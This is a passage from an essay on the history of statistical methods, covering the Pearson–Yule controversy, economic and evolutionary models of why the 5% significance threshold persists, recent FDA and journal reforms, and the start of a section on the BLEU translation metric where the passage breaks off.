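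MacKenzie also considers who took which side. The people who developed and defended the tetrachoric coefficient came largely from Pearson's circle, and they applied it, in MacKenzie's words, "primarily in the eugenic field". David Heron, who attacked Yule in 1911 and again with Pearson in 1913, held a fellowship in the Eugenics Laboratory that Pearson directed. Yule had no laboratory or school of his own. Edgeworth, who praised Yule's work in 1912, was an economist. Greenwood had studied with Pearson and partly defended him in 1912, but he worked on medical statistics and by 1915 was publishing with Yule on inoculation against typhoid and cholera.

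This pattern fits MacKenzie's account, but people also tend to defend the methods of whoever trained and employs them, and Pearson had proposed Heron for his post. Ylikoski calls this kind of explanation "intentional filtering". Some people control the work of others, so the goals of those in charge explain what their subordinates do, even if the subordinates don't share those goals. Heron may have been a convinced eugenist, a loyal assistant or both. Greenwood's case is more informative because he moved towards Yule after taking up problems like Yule's, but it is only one case.

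### Whether eugenics drove the research

Pearson connected correlation with eugenics in a 1910 public address, "Nature and Nurture". *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics* (Magnello, 1999) describes how he compared two groups of coefficients. Correlations between siblings for stature, eye colour and head shape ran from 0.43 to 0.65. Correlations between children's traits and their circumstances, such as a child's weight and the father's wages, ran from 0.00 to 0.11. Pearson concluded that the influence of environment was "not one-fifth that of heredity". His argument depends on comparing coefficients from very different data on one scale. It is also weak, because siblings share a home as well as ancestors. Magnello adds that an unrepresentative sample, or the way Pearson constructed his variables, could have produced the low correlations with circumstances.

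Magnello nevertheless thinks that historians have greatly exaggerated the place of eugenics in Pearson's statistics. Her evidence comes from Pearson's letters and the records of his laboratories. When Galton asked him in 1906 to take over the Eugenics Record Office, Pearson hesitated, replying that his biometric methods (statistical methods for studying living things) were probably not what Galton wanted, partly because they were so slow. The data for one of his studies of schoolchildren had taken five years to collect and another two to prepare for analysis. He took charge in February 1907 as a favour, and after a year he offered to hand over to someone else. He wrote that he would turn to astronomy if eugenics and even biometry were closed down.

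According to Magnello, Pearson then kept the Eugenics Laboratory separate from his Biometric Laboratory, with its own rooms, accounts, journals and methods. The eugenics staff mainly drew up family pedigrees, some with up to 400 relatives, and calculated actuarial death rates, using correlations as a supplement. Magnello also rejects MacKenzie's claim that the eugenic work needed the tetrachoric coefficient, because the method requires continuous, normally distributed variables, and many that interested Pearson did not meet this requirement.

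Her evidence about where the coefficient came from is strong. Pearson published it in 1900, seven years before he ran a eugenics laboratory. He had come to statistics through the zoologist Raphael Weldon, whom he met in 1891 and who wanted to detect natural selection in animal measurements. In 1904, *On the Theory of Contingency* took up larger tables and mentioned the coat colours of related horses and dogs, with up to 25 classes, alongside human eye colour and vaccination. Pearson issued it in a series of contributions to the theory of evolution, and he still used that series title for his 1912 memoir on association.

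But the two laboratories could have shared a purpose even though they had separate rooms. Pearson could have pursued eugenic questions in the Biometric Laboratory, and his lecture on mental inheritance dates from before the Eugenics Laboratory existed. He could also have believed in eugenics even if he disliked running an office for Galton. Magnello's argument from the conditions of the method is less persuasive, because it concerns what Pearson ought to have done, and in practice he used the tetrachoric for eye colour, where Yule showed that the assumption failed. Magnello writes that the Eugenics Laboratory used phi for true dichotomies such as vaccinated and unvaccinated, but a few pages later she gives vaccination and recovery as an example for the tetrachoric.

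A later study shows more clearly how the coefficient was used in eugenics. In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul published an investigation of Jewish immigrant children at a school in East London, asking among other things whether children of literate parents were more intelligent. *Karl Pearson and Eugenics* (Delzell and Poliak, 2012) reanalysed the study. Pearson and Moul started with seven grades of intelligence, found no convincing relationship, merged the grades into two and calculated tetrachoric correlations. The upper group included 164 of the 286 boys with two literate parents (57%) and 155 of the 321 other boys (48%).

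Pearson and Moul accepted that the relationship was slight, and that a literacy test for immigrants would do little to raise the ability of the next generation. They then asked whether an illiterate man could make a good citizen anyway. Pearson still used the coefficient in eugenic work, but his case for restricting immigration didn't depend on it here. Q is also low for these boys, at 0.18. The choice of coefficient mattered much more when he claimed that people inherit mental and bodily traits to the same degree.

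Eugenics was therefore one reason to want comparable coefficients, and the study of evolution was another. A biologist who cared only about natural selection might also have wanted to know whether horses inherit coat colour as strongly as people inherit height. Pearson might therefore have made the same choice in 1900 without eugenics. Eugenics better explains his interest in temper and intelligence, and the money and posts that kept the work going. MacKenzie's doctoral thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, gives eugenics a major role in the growth of statistics as an institution, and Galton's bequest paid for the chair of eugenics that Pearson took in 1911.

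### From class to eugenics

In his book's chapter on the eugenics movement, MacKenzie found that its leading members were mostly professionals, such as doctors, scientists and university teachers, rather than landowners, businessmen or manual workers. He suggested that eugenics appealed to them because they owed their position to education and mental skill rather than land or capital. If ability was inherited and was what a nation most needed, their position was natural and deserved, and experts like them should have a larger say in how the country was run.

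The interests of the professional middle class may well explain part of the eugenics movement's appeal, although most professionals never joined it. Those interests are much harder to connect with the choice between two coefficients. Pearson was the son of a barrister and Yule the son of an official in the Indian Civil Service, and both made their living from professional work, so their class cannot by itself explain why they disagreed.

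MacKenzie was aware of the difficulty. In *Hereditary Genius*, a review of the 1981 book, the geneticist and statistician Edwards quotes MacKenzie's admission that Pearson's intellectual position was "unique" and that the case provides only "an instance of a 'match' of beliefs and social interests". MacKenzie anticipated the objection, arguing that a social tendency need not appear in most individuals and that exceptional people may reveal it best. That is possible, but if a tendency can be absent from most people, finding it in one man is weak evidence that it exists. Testing it would require data on a larger group of statisticians, including their backgrounds, their views on eugenics and the coefficients they used.

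The same problem arises in a related dispute. Pearson and Weldon, who studied gradual variation, also quarrelled with the biologist William Bateson, who championed Mendel's theory of discrete hereditary factors. MacKenzie and Barry Barnes argued in 1975 that nobody could explain this controversy without sociological factors. In *The Dimensions of Scientific Controversy* (1989), Olby doubted that their analysis explained Weldon's opposition to Bateson, even if it explained Pearson's. Barnes had linked Bateson's hostility to eugenics with land, the countryside and scripture, but Olby notes that Bateson owned no land and was decidedly agnostic. Edwards found further mistakes in MacKenzie's account of Bateson's career, including the claim that Bateson's father had been more successful at Cambridge than his son. These errors don't concern Yule, but they show how easily an analyst can make someone's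 life appear to fit a class explanation.

Class might have worked less directly, by influencing which research found support. Ylikoski describes explanations in which interests act as a selection environment, so that some ideas prosper even though nobody adopts them to serve those interests. On this account, Pearson need not have thought about his class at all. Professionals who liked eugenics would have supplied audiences, recruits and money, so statistical work on heredity would have grown faster than other statistical work. In his thesis, MacKenzie suggests that social interests "generated and sustained" the controversies. That wording fits this account, since interests can sustain a research programme that began for other reasons. However, the known patrons are a mixed group. Galton was a rich individual with a private enthusiasm, and the Drapers' Company, an old City of London guild,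 helped to pay for the Biometric Laboratory.

### How to attribute an interest

In a 1981 article, *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science*, Steve Woolgar objected to the method of explaining scientists' views by their interests, using MacKenzie's account of Pearson and Yule as a main example. He argued that sociologists construct these interests rather than discover them in the archives. They pick out a difference between two scientists, set other explanations aside and describe the men's backgrounds so that the difference seems to follow. Because everyone has many interests, an analyst can nearly always find one that fits. Woolgar thought sociologists should study how scientists themselves attribute interests to one another.

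In 1913, Pearson and Heron attributed the appeal of Yule's methods to how easily untrained people could use them. They offered no comparable explanation of their own preference. Ylikoski observes that scientists usually talk about interests in this one-sided way, to explain beliefs they think are false.

Barnes and MacKenzie replied to Woolgar in the same journal. Barnes argued that describing how scientists argue doesn't explain why they went one way when their existing knowledge allowed several, and that their goals help explain it. MacKenzie denied that he had treated interests as observable forces. He saw his attributions of interests as ordinary historical inferences that evidence could correct. Woolgar (1981) answered them in *Critique and criticism* from the standpoint of ethnomethodology, a school of sociology that studies how people make sense of one another's conduct.

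Woolgar's worry is serious for the claim about class, because MacKenzie had to infer both the interest and its influence on Pearson. It is less serious for the claim about research goals. Pearson said in print that he wanted to compare attributes with measured traits, and this goal helps to explain which feature he kept in 1912, as well as the earlier choice that led MacKenzie to it. If an analyst had invented an interest to fit one decision, it would be unlikely to fit the next one too.

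Ylikoski thinks that Woolgar misunderstood interest explanations, but he also thinks the sociologists had no detailed theory of interests and were often vague about what they wanted to explain. Part of the confusion comes from the word "interest". Scientists usually use it to mean a motive that interferes with good work, such as money or a career, but sociologists of knowledge also count scientific goals, such as measuring heredity accurately. The claim that an interest shaped Pearson's choice therefore does not imply that the choice was biased.

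Edwards asked in turn what drives the sociologist. MacKenzie partly answered this in an interview (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018). He first came into contact with Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit through meetings on social responsibility in science, which he says he attended "because I was a radical". The Strong Programme's explanations are meant to apply to sociologists as well. MacKenzie's politics may have made him readier to see class interests in statistics, but they do not make him wrong, just as Pearson's eugenics does not make the tetrachoric coefficient wrong.

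### Whether the technical disagreement is enough

Many accounts of the dispute leave out social interests. Goldthorpe's *The English Statisticians* (2021) presents Galton, Pearson and Yule as joint creators of a new statistics that later became essential to sociology. He says their main concern was evolutionary biology, though they also addressed social questions. He writes that Pearson and Yule pioneered the analysis of contingency tables "in the course of a fierce controversy", which he treats as an episode in the improvement of a technique. His description of their concerns fits Pearson better than Yule, but he agrees with Magnello in placing evolution ahead of eugenics.

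Ekström also treats the issue as technical. To choose between the tetrachoric coefficient and phi, a researcher has to decide whether the variables underlying the data are continuous or discrete. Pearson and Yule disagreed about this for smallpox deaths, and a statistician today can follow both men's arguments without knowing their politics.

The technical arguments explain what Pearson and Yule wrote and why neither could refute the other. But they don't explain why Pearson cared so much about keeping a coefficient stable when the cutoff moves, and Yule about keeping it stable when a hospital treats more of its patients. Both understood the mathematics, and by 1912 both had seen the same tables. Their research goals explain this difference, and a historian can accept that without accepting any claim about class.

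Edwards might agree. He praised MacKenzie's chapter on contingency tables for breaking new ground but called the book's social theory unnecessary, "for where it is successful it is obvious". It may be obvious that people choose tools to suit their purposes, but historians still have to find out what those purposes were. MacKenzie did this for Pearson and Yule, and that part of his work has held up better than his account of the professional middle class.

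### The choice as a bargain

An economist could retell the story without the word "interest". Each man chose the coefficient that served his goals at the least cost. Let *v* be the value of being able to compare one table with ordinary correlations, *k* the extra labour of calculating the tetrachoric coefficient for it, and *e* the expected harm if the hidden variables are not normal. There is also a fixed cost *F*, for calculating machines and training, which a laboratory spreads over *n* tables. The tetrachoric coefficient is worth using when

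*v* > *k* + *e* + *F*/*n*.

For Pearson, *v* was large because his conclusions about heredity rested on such comparisons. The coefficient was also easy for him to use. Magnello reports that when Pearson planned the Eugenics Laboratory, he asked for a Brunsviga calculating machine, books of statistical tables and a paid human computer for three or four days a week. He had many tables to process, so *F*/*n* was small. For Yule, *v* was close to zero, so he would have rejected the coefficient even if using it had taken no effort. He also rated *e* higher, because he had tested the assumption and found that it failed. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* warns that only advanced students would be able to follow Pearson's memoir of 1900, so *k* was also high for most of Yule's readers.

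The difficulty of the calculations was partly a result of earlier choices. Pearson's laboratory had machines and trained staff because he had already committed himself to laborious methods. He also kept reducing the labour, and his 1912 memoir came with two charts, drawn by his colleague Soper, to save readers some of the calculation. Ease of calculation also seems to have mattered less than purpose. Computers have since made the tetrachoric coefficient easy to calculate, but medical researchers still prefer the odds ratio. Habit may be part of the reason, but they also seldom need what the tetrachoric coefficient offers.

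This reading is similar to MacKenzie's cognitive interests. In both, people choose a tool that suits their goal, and would have chosen a different tool if they had a different goal. Ylikoski counts such practical reasoning as a standard form of interest explanation. The economist's version also includes costs, so it predicts that two people with the same goal will choose differently if one has a laboratory and the other works alone.

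Self-interest can also help explain why Pearson was so fierce in 1913. Ylikoski discusses a model, proposed by Bruno Latour and Woolgar himself, in which scientists act like entrepreneurs who invest their credibility to gain more. By 1913 Pearson had more than a decade of published tetrachoric correlations to protect, and if Yule was right, many of them were worth much less. Ylikoski also discusses Philip Pettit's idea that self-interest can be a standby cause, which does nothing while other motives are enough but takes over if they weaken. Pearson may have chosen the coefficient for its scientific use and then defended it more stubbornly because his reputation was at stake. But the model fits his tone better than his conduct, because only a year earlier he had proposed a replacement that did not assume normality.

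The economist's version takes *v* as given, so it cannot explain why Pearson valued comparisons between eye colour and height, or why Yule did not. MacKenzie's explanation was eugenics and, behind it, class. Pearson himself credited Weldon, who, he wrote, "changed the whole drift of my work". If he was right, the goal came largely from friendship and timing, since Weldon brought him questions about evolution just as he was beginning to devise statistical methods. Pearson's recollections were not always reliable. Magnello notes that he was cautious about Galton's book on heredity when it appeared in 1889, but in 1934, at 78, he remembered its influence much more favourably. Historians can also check his account of Weldon against nearly a thousand letters between Pearson, Weldon and Weldon's wife, many of them from the years when Pearson was changing his field.

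## Why the 5 percent significance threshold lasts

Greenwood calculated that a difference of two smallpox deaths against none would arise about one time in ten if vaccination had no effect. Statisticians now call this figure a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if a given hypothesis is true. That hypothesis is usually the "null hypothesis", for example that a treatment does nothing. In psychology, medicine and many other fields, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05. Critics have attacked the threshold as arbitrary for decades, but researchers still use it.

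An error rate is a property of a test rather than of one set of data. A researcher who decides in advance to reject the null hypothesis whenever p is below 0.05 will wrongly reject it in 5% of cases where it is true. Statisticians call this mistake a Type I error, or false positive, and write its rate as α. A test can also miss a real effect, which is a Type II error. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses such an effect 20% of the time.

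### Fisher against Neyman and Pearson

The British statistician Ronald Fisher used p as a measure of evidence. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935) he called it "usual and convenient" to take 5% as a standard and to ignore results that fell short of it. But Gigerenzer (2004) points out in *Mindless statistics* that Fisher had changed his mind by 1956. Fisher then thought that no scientist should use a fixed level, and that researchers should report the exact value, say 0.02, and judge it in light of everything else they knew.

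Jerzy Neyman and Karl Pearson's son Egon wanted a rule for making decisions. In their method, a researcher names two rival hypotheses and decides before the experiment how often she will tolerate each kind of error. These error rates determine the sample size and the cutoff. She then acts on the result, whether or not she believes it.

Gigerenzer's example is a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. The plates should average 8 mm, and an average of 10 mm would endanger patients. Selling dangerous plates is much worse than stopping production needlessly, so the manufacturer accepts a false alarm on one good day in ten but a miss on only one bad day in a thousand. If single plates vary with a standard deviation of 2 mm, she has to measure 20 plates a day and stop production when their average is above about 8.57 mm. Her α is the false alarm rate, 0.10, and she would choose a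 different one if the plates were for garden furniture. She stops production whether the average is 8.6 mm or 11 mm, whereas Fisher would have regarded 11 mm as far stronger evidence.

Textbook writers in psychology combined the two approaches into what Gigerenzer calls the "null ritual". The researcher tests only the hypothesis of no difference, without stating what her own theory predicts, and accepts her theory if p is below 0.05. She follows this procedure every time. The single null hypothesis comes from Fisher and the yes-or-no decision from Neyman and Pearson, but the ritual omits Neyman and Pearson's step of setting the error rates according to how serious each kind of error would be. Gigerenzer thinks all three men would have rejected it.

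Other writers dispute this history. Replication Index's *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025) argues that psychologists never adopted Neyman and Pearson's framework and that their practice is "pure Fisher". Error Statistics' *Gigerenzer at the PSA* (2016) objects to the common view that Neyman and Pearson's methods are useful only for checking batches of goods, not for drawing conclusions. The disagreement about Fisher depends partly on which period of his work one means, since he did recommend 5% as a standard in 1935. Textbooks also teach statistical power, a concept from Neyman and Pearson, though Gigerenzer notes that they tend to omit it from their examples. On either account, psychologists kept a fixed threshold without weighing the consequences of errors, which could have justified it.

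### How psychology took up the mixture

According to Gigerenzer, the null ritual became established in psychology's courses, journals and professional associations in the mid-1950s. Science News' *How the strange idea of 'statistical significance' was born* reports his explanation that between 1940 and 1955 psychologists wanted to show that their field had practical value, especially to educators, and looked for an objective way to tell real findings from chance. A single procedure with one cutoff suited this aim better than a choice between competing schools of statistics. MacKenzie looked for a similar social interest in Pearson's case, but this one belongs to a profession rather than a class, which makes it easier to connect with the choice of method.

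Editors and publishers had their own reasons to favor significance tests. In 1962 Arthur Melton, the outgoing editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, made clear that he preferred p-values below 0.01. Gigerenzer observes that small p-values gave editors a convenient way to choose papers when the numbers of psychologists, journals and articles were growing fast. He also tells of a textbook author who had removed a chapter on Bayesian statistics, the approach that assigns probabilities to hypotheses. The author said that his publisher had demanded a cookbook with one recipe, that researchers only wanted to get published, and that universities promoted them by the number of their papers. He also admitted to being a Bayesian. This account rests on one conversation with a man who had reason to blame others, though the cuts to his book did happen.

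Many psychologists have also misunderstood what a p-value means. In a study by Haller and Krauss that Gigerenzer describes, participants judged six false statements about a result with p = 0.01, for example that it gives the probability that the null hypothesis is true. All 44 students accepted at least one, as did 90% of the 39 lecturers and professors and 80% of the 30 teachers of statistics. All six mistakes make a p-value look more informative than it is, and Gigerenzer believes that the ritual would not survive without them. Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because drug regulators also use a threshold, and they employ statisticians who understand p-values well.

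Gigerenzer's account is also somewhat one-sided by the standard of the symmetry principle. He says ordinary researchers follow the ritual because of their careers and anxieties, while he presents the famous psychologists who rejected it, such as B. F. Skinner, as simply thinking more clearly. But Skinner's followers had little use for tests of differences between group averages because they typically studied a few individuals closely, and they founded a journal where they could publish without such tests.

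Geoffrey Loftus tried to reduce routine significance testing when he edited *Memory and Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, but the change did not last. He asked authors to present averages with error bars instead. The share of articles that relied only on the null ritual fell from 53% under his predecessor to 32% under Loftus. It was back at 55% in 2000 under his successor, who did not comment on statistics in her editorial. During Loftus's term, only 6% of articles gave the descriptive statistics he wanted and left out the ritual.

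The fall and the later rise suggest that editors have some influence. But most authors kept their p-values even after the editor said they could leave them out, so his demands were not the main reason the practice lasted. They may have wanted a paper that they could send elsewhere if he rejected it. This would be coordination, as when machine translation researchers report the BLEU score because everyone else does. Lack of skill was another obstacle. Loftus found that many authors didn't know how to get a confidence interval from their software. He estimated that he had asked for about 300 and calculated about 100 himself.

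### A threshold that deters worthless trials

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) gives a reason a regulator might sensibly want a strict threshold. It models the approval of a new treatment as a game between a regulator and a sponsor, such as a drug company.

1. The regulator announces which trial results will lead to approval, and commits itself to that rule.
2. The sponsor, who knows how good the treatment is, decides whether to pay for a trial.
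3. The trial produces data, and the regulator applies the rule.

Let *C* be the cost of the trial, *G* the sponsor's gain from approval, and α the probability that a worthless treatment passes. A sponsor with a worthless treatment can expect a profit of α*G* − *C* from running the trial. It will not bother if this is negative, that is, if

α < *C*/*G*.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $200 million. Then *C*/*G* is 10/200, or 0.05. If the regulator sets α at 0.10, a sponsor with a useless pill expects to win $20 million from a $10 million trial, so it runs the trial. At 0.05 it breaks even on average, and at any lower level it loses money. A sponsor whose drug works and has an 80% chance of passing expects a profit of $150 million, so it goes ahead. Setting α at 0.01 would also keep out the useless pills, but it would reject more good drugs than 0.05 does.

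Such a rule solves a problem that had troubled decision theorists, which is how to justify a threshold as strict as 5%. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, notes that a regulator who only wanted the better of two treatments should choose whichever did better in the trial, a threshold of 50%. To justify 5%, the regulator would have to count every false approval as 19 times worse than a false rejection. If it weighed errors by how much harm they did, the factor would have to be 102, and a more ordinary factor of 3 would give a threshold of 34%. In Tetenov's model, the threshold is strict because useless treatments are easy to think of, and a lenient regulator would encourage people to test them.

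The model also helps explain why a strict threshold might last. Sponsors deterred by the threshold never apply, so the regulator cannot count them. It therefore has little evidence about what would happen under a looser rule, and a cautious official will leave the rule alone. A regulator with a definite estimate of the numbers of good and bad treatments would do best with a threshold looser than *C*/*G*, because approving more good treatments would make up for a few slightly harmful approvals. The best threshold approaches *C*/*G* only as the assumed share of bad treatments approaches 100%.

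The threshold still deters a sponsor who could run many trials, because the sponsor pays for each one, and if one trial loses money on average, so do ten. Extra analyses of the same trial, however, cost almost nothing. A sponsor who could test ten unrelated outcomes in the $10 million trial, and win approval with any of them, would have a 40% chance of a false pass at the 0.05 level and an expected gain of $80 million. Searching through analyses for a significant result is called p-hacking. McCloskey and Michaillat, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, calculate stricter cutoffs that keep the rate of false positives at the nominal level even after researchers adjust their p-hacking to the new cutoff. Drug regulators limit p-hacking by making sponsors name the main outcome and the analysis in advance.

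Deterrence can also fail if sponsors are unsure about their treatment and would earn far more from a very good one than from a useless one. In one of Tetenov's examples, the sponsor thinks its treatment is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be good. Approval of a good treatment would be worth 20 times the cost of the trial, so the sponsor runs the trial, although the regulator can expect more harm than benefit.

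The figures for real drugs fit a 5% threshold only loosely. In lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov puts the average cost of a Phase III trial, the large last stage before approval, at $119.2 million and the average value of approval at $802 million, which implies a threshold of 14.9%. The value of approval is a rough proxy because Tetenov took it from research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study found to be about equal to profits. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell 5.5 times as much as the average, the threshold is 2.7%. The theory therefore supports a strict threshold for drug trials, but one that varies by drug.

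It also doesn't explain why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been much stricter than this. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes the agency's usual standard as two successful trials with p below 0.05, or one large trial at several centres with p below 0.005. A test at 0.05 normally counts differences in both directions, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour and would pass two such trials about once in 1,600 attempts. The FDA may have aims besides deterrence, such as giving doctors accurate information. Its officials may also expect more blame for approving a harmful drug than for rejecting a good one, an incentive the model leaves out.

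### Laboratories that copy success

Tetenov's sponsors calculate their profits, but *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that poor methods can spread even among researchers who don't calculate what they gain and never cheat. This can happen if methods differ, some lead to more publications, and younger researchers learn their methods from those who have succeeded.

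Jacob Cohen warned psychologists in 1962 that most of their studies were too small, and others repeated the warning for decades. Smaldino and McElreath combined 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011, and found no sign that power had increased. The average power to detect a small effect, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, was 24%. A study that compares two groups has this power with about 80 people in each, and would need nearly 400 in each to reach 80%.

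Researchers may have known that small studies are cheap and chosen them deliberately, or the job market may have favoured those who ran small studies in good faith. Since the reviews could not show which, Smaldino and McElreath built a model to see whether selection alone would be enough. It has 100 laboratories, each with a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, and it repeats these steps a million times:

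1. Each laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*, so careful laboratories do fewer studies.
2. Of the new hypotheses that laboratories test, 10% are true. A laboratory with power *W* detects a true one with probability *W* and wrongly confirms a false one with probability *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).
3. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.
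4. One laboratory closes, the oldest of ten drawn at random. The most successful of another ten founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

"Power" here means the chance of detecting a true effect by all of a laboratory's methods together, including flexible choices made after seeing the data, and not just the power of a statistical test. At the start *W* is 0.8 and *e* is 75, which gives the conventional 5% rate of false positives. The formulas show what a laboratory gains by lowering its effort:

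| | *e* = 75 | *e* = 15 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study at each step | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Publications per 100 steps | 8 | 20 | 68 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 69% | 88% |

Even for the careful laboratory, 36% of publications are false, because 90% of the hypotheses it tests are false. The careless laboratory publishes more than eight times as much, so in the simulations that held power constant, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. In those that held effort constant and let power change, laboratories ended up confirming every hypothesis they tested.

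Replication did not prevent the decline in effort. In one set of runs, a failed replication took away 100 times the credit the original laboratory had gained from the finding, and laboratories could always publish replications for half the credit of a new result. Effort still fell. Even making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline, because new laboratories copy the most successful ones. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores.

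The model shows that selection can ruin methods without bad intentions, but it is less clear that this happened in psychology. Smaldino and McElreath's survey measured the power of statistical tests, while their model fixes a broader kind of power at 0.8 as effort declines, so the survey supports the model only indirectly. They also assume that publications determine success, though they acknowledge that hiring committees consider other things. Part of this assumption is well documented. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research organisation CNRS in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had published 22, according to a study they cite.

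The model helps to explain why a weak significance threshold lasts, although it represents only whether journals will publish a result, not the threshold itself. A laboratory that holds itself to a stricter threshold will publish less. Suppose a careful laboratory tests 100 new hypotheses, ten of them true. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, it gets 12.5 positive results on average, 4.5 of them false. If it switches to 0.005 with the same sample sizes, its power falls to about 50% and it gets only about 5.5 positive results, 0.5 of them false. Its findings are far more reliable, but it has less than half as many to publish. To get back to 80% power, it would need about 70% more participants in each study.

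### Attempts to change the threshold

In 2015 the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values from its articles. It went further than Loftus by also banning confidence intervals. Some journals in other fields have since taken milder steps. *Statistical Significance, p-Values, and the Reporting of Uncertainty* (Imbens, 2021) describes journals that remove the stars marking significant results before publication, and some that allow no hypothesis tests.

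In March 2016, the American Statistical Association issued a statement warning against common misreadings of p-values. The association said that a p-value does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that people should not base scientific or policy decisions only on whether p passes a threshold. But the statement did not change the rewards for significant results. A few months later, Smaldino and McElreath pointed out that statisticians had been issuing such guidelines for decades without much success.

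In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and many colleagues proposed keeping a common threshold but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should instead justify the level they choose for each study, which is close to what Neyman and Pearson had wanted. Replication Index estimated that the share of false positives in one body of research was about 2% at the 0.005 level. In other areas a threshold of 0.01 kept the estimate below 5%, but in some even 0.001 did not. These differences support Lakens's argument that one level won't suit every field. But a researcher cannot choose a common threshold to fit her result, whereas readers would have to check every individual justification.

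Neither proposal has replaced 0.05, but fewer of the significant results in psychology now fall just below it. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) examined 240,355 articles published between 2004 and 2024. Between 2004 and 2011, 32% of significant p-values lay between 0.01 and 0.05, where findings are less likely to replicate. By 2024 this had fallen to nearly 26%, about the share expected from studies with 80% power. Larger samples explain part of the change. In *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Bogdan reports that the median sample in social psychology was about 80 to 100 people before 2014 and has since risen to about 250.

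Other data fit a recent improvement rather than a slow one. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, found that power rose only slightly in 35,515 psychology papers published between 1975 and 2017. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* found that the share of sampled articles reporting a power calculation rose from 10% in 2015 and 2016 to 30% in 2020 and 2021, though most still reported none.

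Larger samples do not fix every problem with the threshold. The psychologist Paul Meehl predicted in 1978 that in large studies without random assignment, about half of all guesses about which of two groups scores higher would be statistically significant, because real groups nearly always differ a little. Gigerenzer describes a test of this by Niels Waller, who had personality questionnaires from more than 81,000 people. For each of 511 questions, a computer guessed at random whether men or women would score higher. In 46% of cases the guess was right and the difference was significant. In a study that large, even a very small p-value is therefore almost no evidence for a theory that predicted which group would score higher.

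In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally require one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, which might come from animal studies or related drugs. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. If the confirmatory evidence had no effect on approvals, a useless drug would now pass one time in 40 (2.5%) instead of one in 1,600. Tetenov's figures suggest that this would still deter most sponsors of useless drugs, since 2.5% is just below the 2.7% he calculated for the top tenth by sales. Drugs with even higher sales would need a stricter test.

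The FDA also became more flexible about the threshold itself. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft says that a one-sided p-value above the usual 0.025 may be acceptable in some circumstances, and that 0.025 may not be strict enough if the drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. A regulator could reasonably adjust the threshold both for how plausible the drug is, as the FDA would, and for what the sponsor stands to gain, as Tetenov would.

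### Who set the payoffs

Neither model explains why the threshold is 5% rather than 4% or 10%. Tetenov's formula gives 5% only for drugs whose trials cost a twentieth of what approval is worth, and Smaldino and McElreath chose their starting values so that the false positive rate would start at 5%. Fisher's 1935 remark explains the number better. A normally distributed result lies more than about two standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time, which made the level easy to remember and calculate with. The models are better at explaining why researchers and regulators kept a threshold about this strict once they had one.

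Both models also take the payoffs as given, whereas a sociologist would ask who set them. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories succeed by publishing, but someone had to decide that universities would hire and promote people by counting their papers. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that evaluators do this because counting is quick and gives a clear ranking, while judging quality takes time they lack. Melton's preference for small p-values helped editors in much the same way. Counting publications therefore gives researchers a reason to keep the 5 percent threshold, which is also a convenient metric.

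In Tetenov's case, governments largely determine both *C* and *G*. Patent law affects how much a company earns from an approved drug, and the regulator's demands affect how much the trial costs. Tetenov notes that the US Orphan Drug Act was meant to lower costs and raise rewards for drugs against rare conditions. Lower costs and higher rewards make more trials worth running, even if the threshold stays the same. Companies can lobby for such laws, so the ratio *C*/*G* is partly the outcome of political bargaining, although in the model the regulator takes it as given and responds to it.

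Recent changes in psychology show that researchers' incentives can change. Bogdan found that top journals tended to publish weaker p-values than other journals before the wave of failed replications that began around 2012, and that they now publish stronger ones. Several journals have also required authors to justify their sample sizes since 2016. These changes are consistent with the model of Smaldino and McElreath, who had argued that methods would keep getting worse unless institutions changed their incentives. But the model cannot explain why editors changed their demands then and not in 1962, when Cohen published his warning. Universities may have changed less than journals. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to report slightly weaker p-values, and Bogdan's analysis of the wording of articles suggests that their preference for subtle and expensive topics explains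 about two thirds of the link between university rank and p-values.

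## BLEU in machine translation

Machine translation researchers relied on one metric, BLEU, for about twenty years, although many of them thought it poor. BLEU scores a translation by the words and phrases it shares with a professional translator's version. Critics argued as early as 2006 that the field depended on it too heavily, but their complaints, like those about the 5 percent threshold, had little effect for a long time. BLEU is easier to study than significance testing because researchers have counted which metrics hundreds of papers used and have checked those metrics against millions of human judgments. The field has also begun to rely on BLEU less, so researchers can study what caused the change.

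### How BLEU works

Suppose the professional translates a sentence as "the nurse gave the patient a new drug", which is called the reference, and a machine translates it as "the nurse gave the patient the drug". The calculation has three steps.

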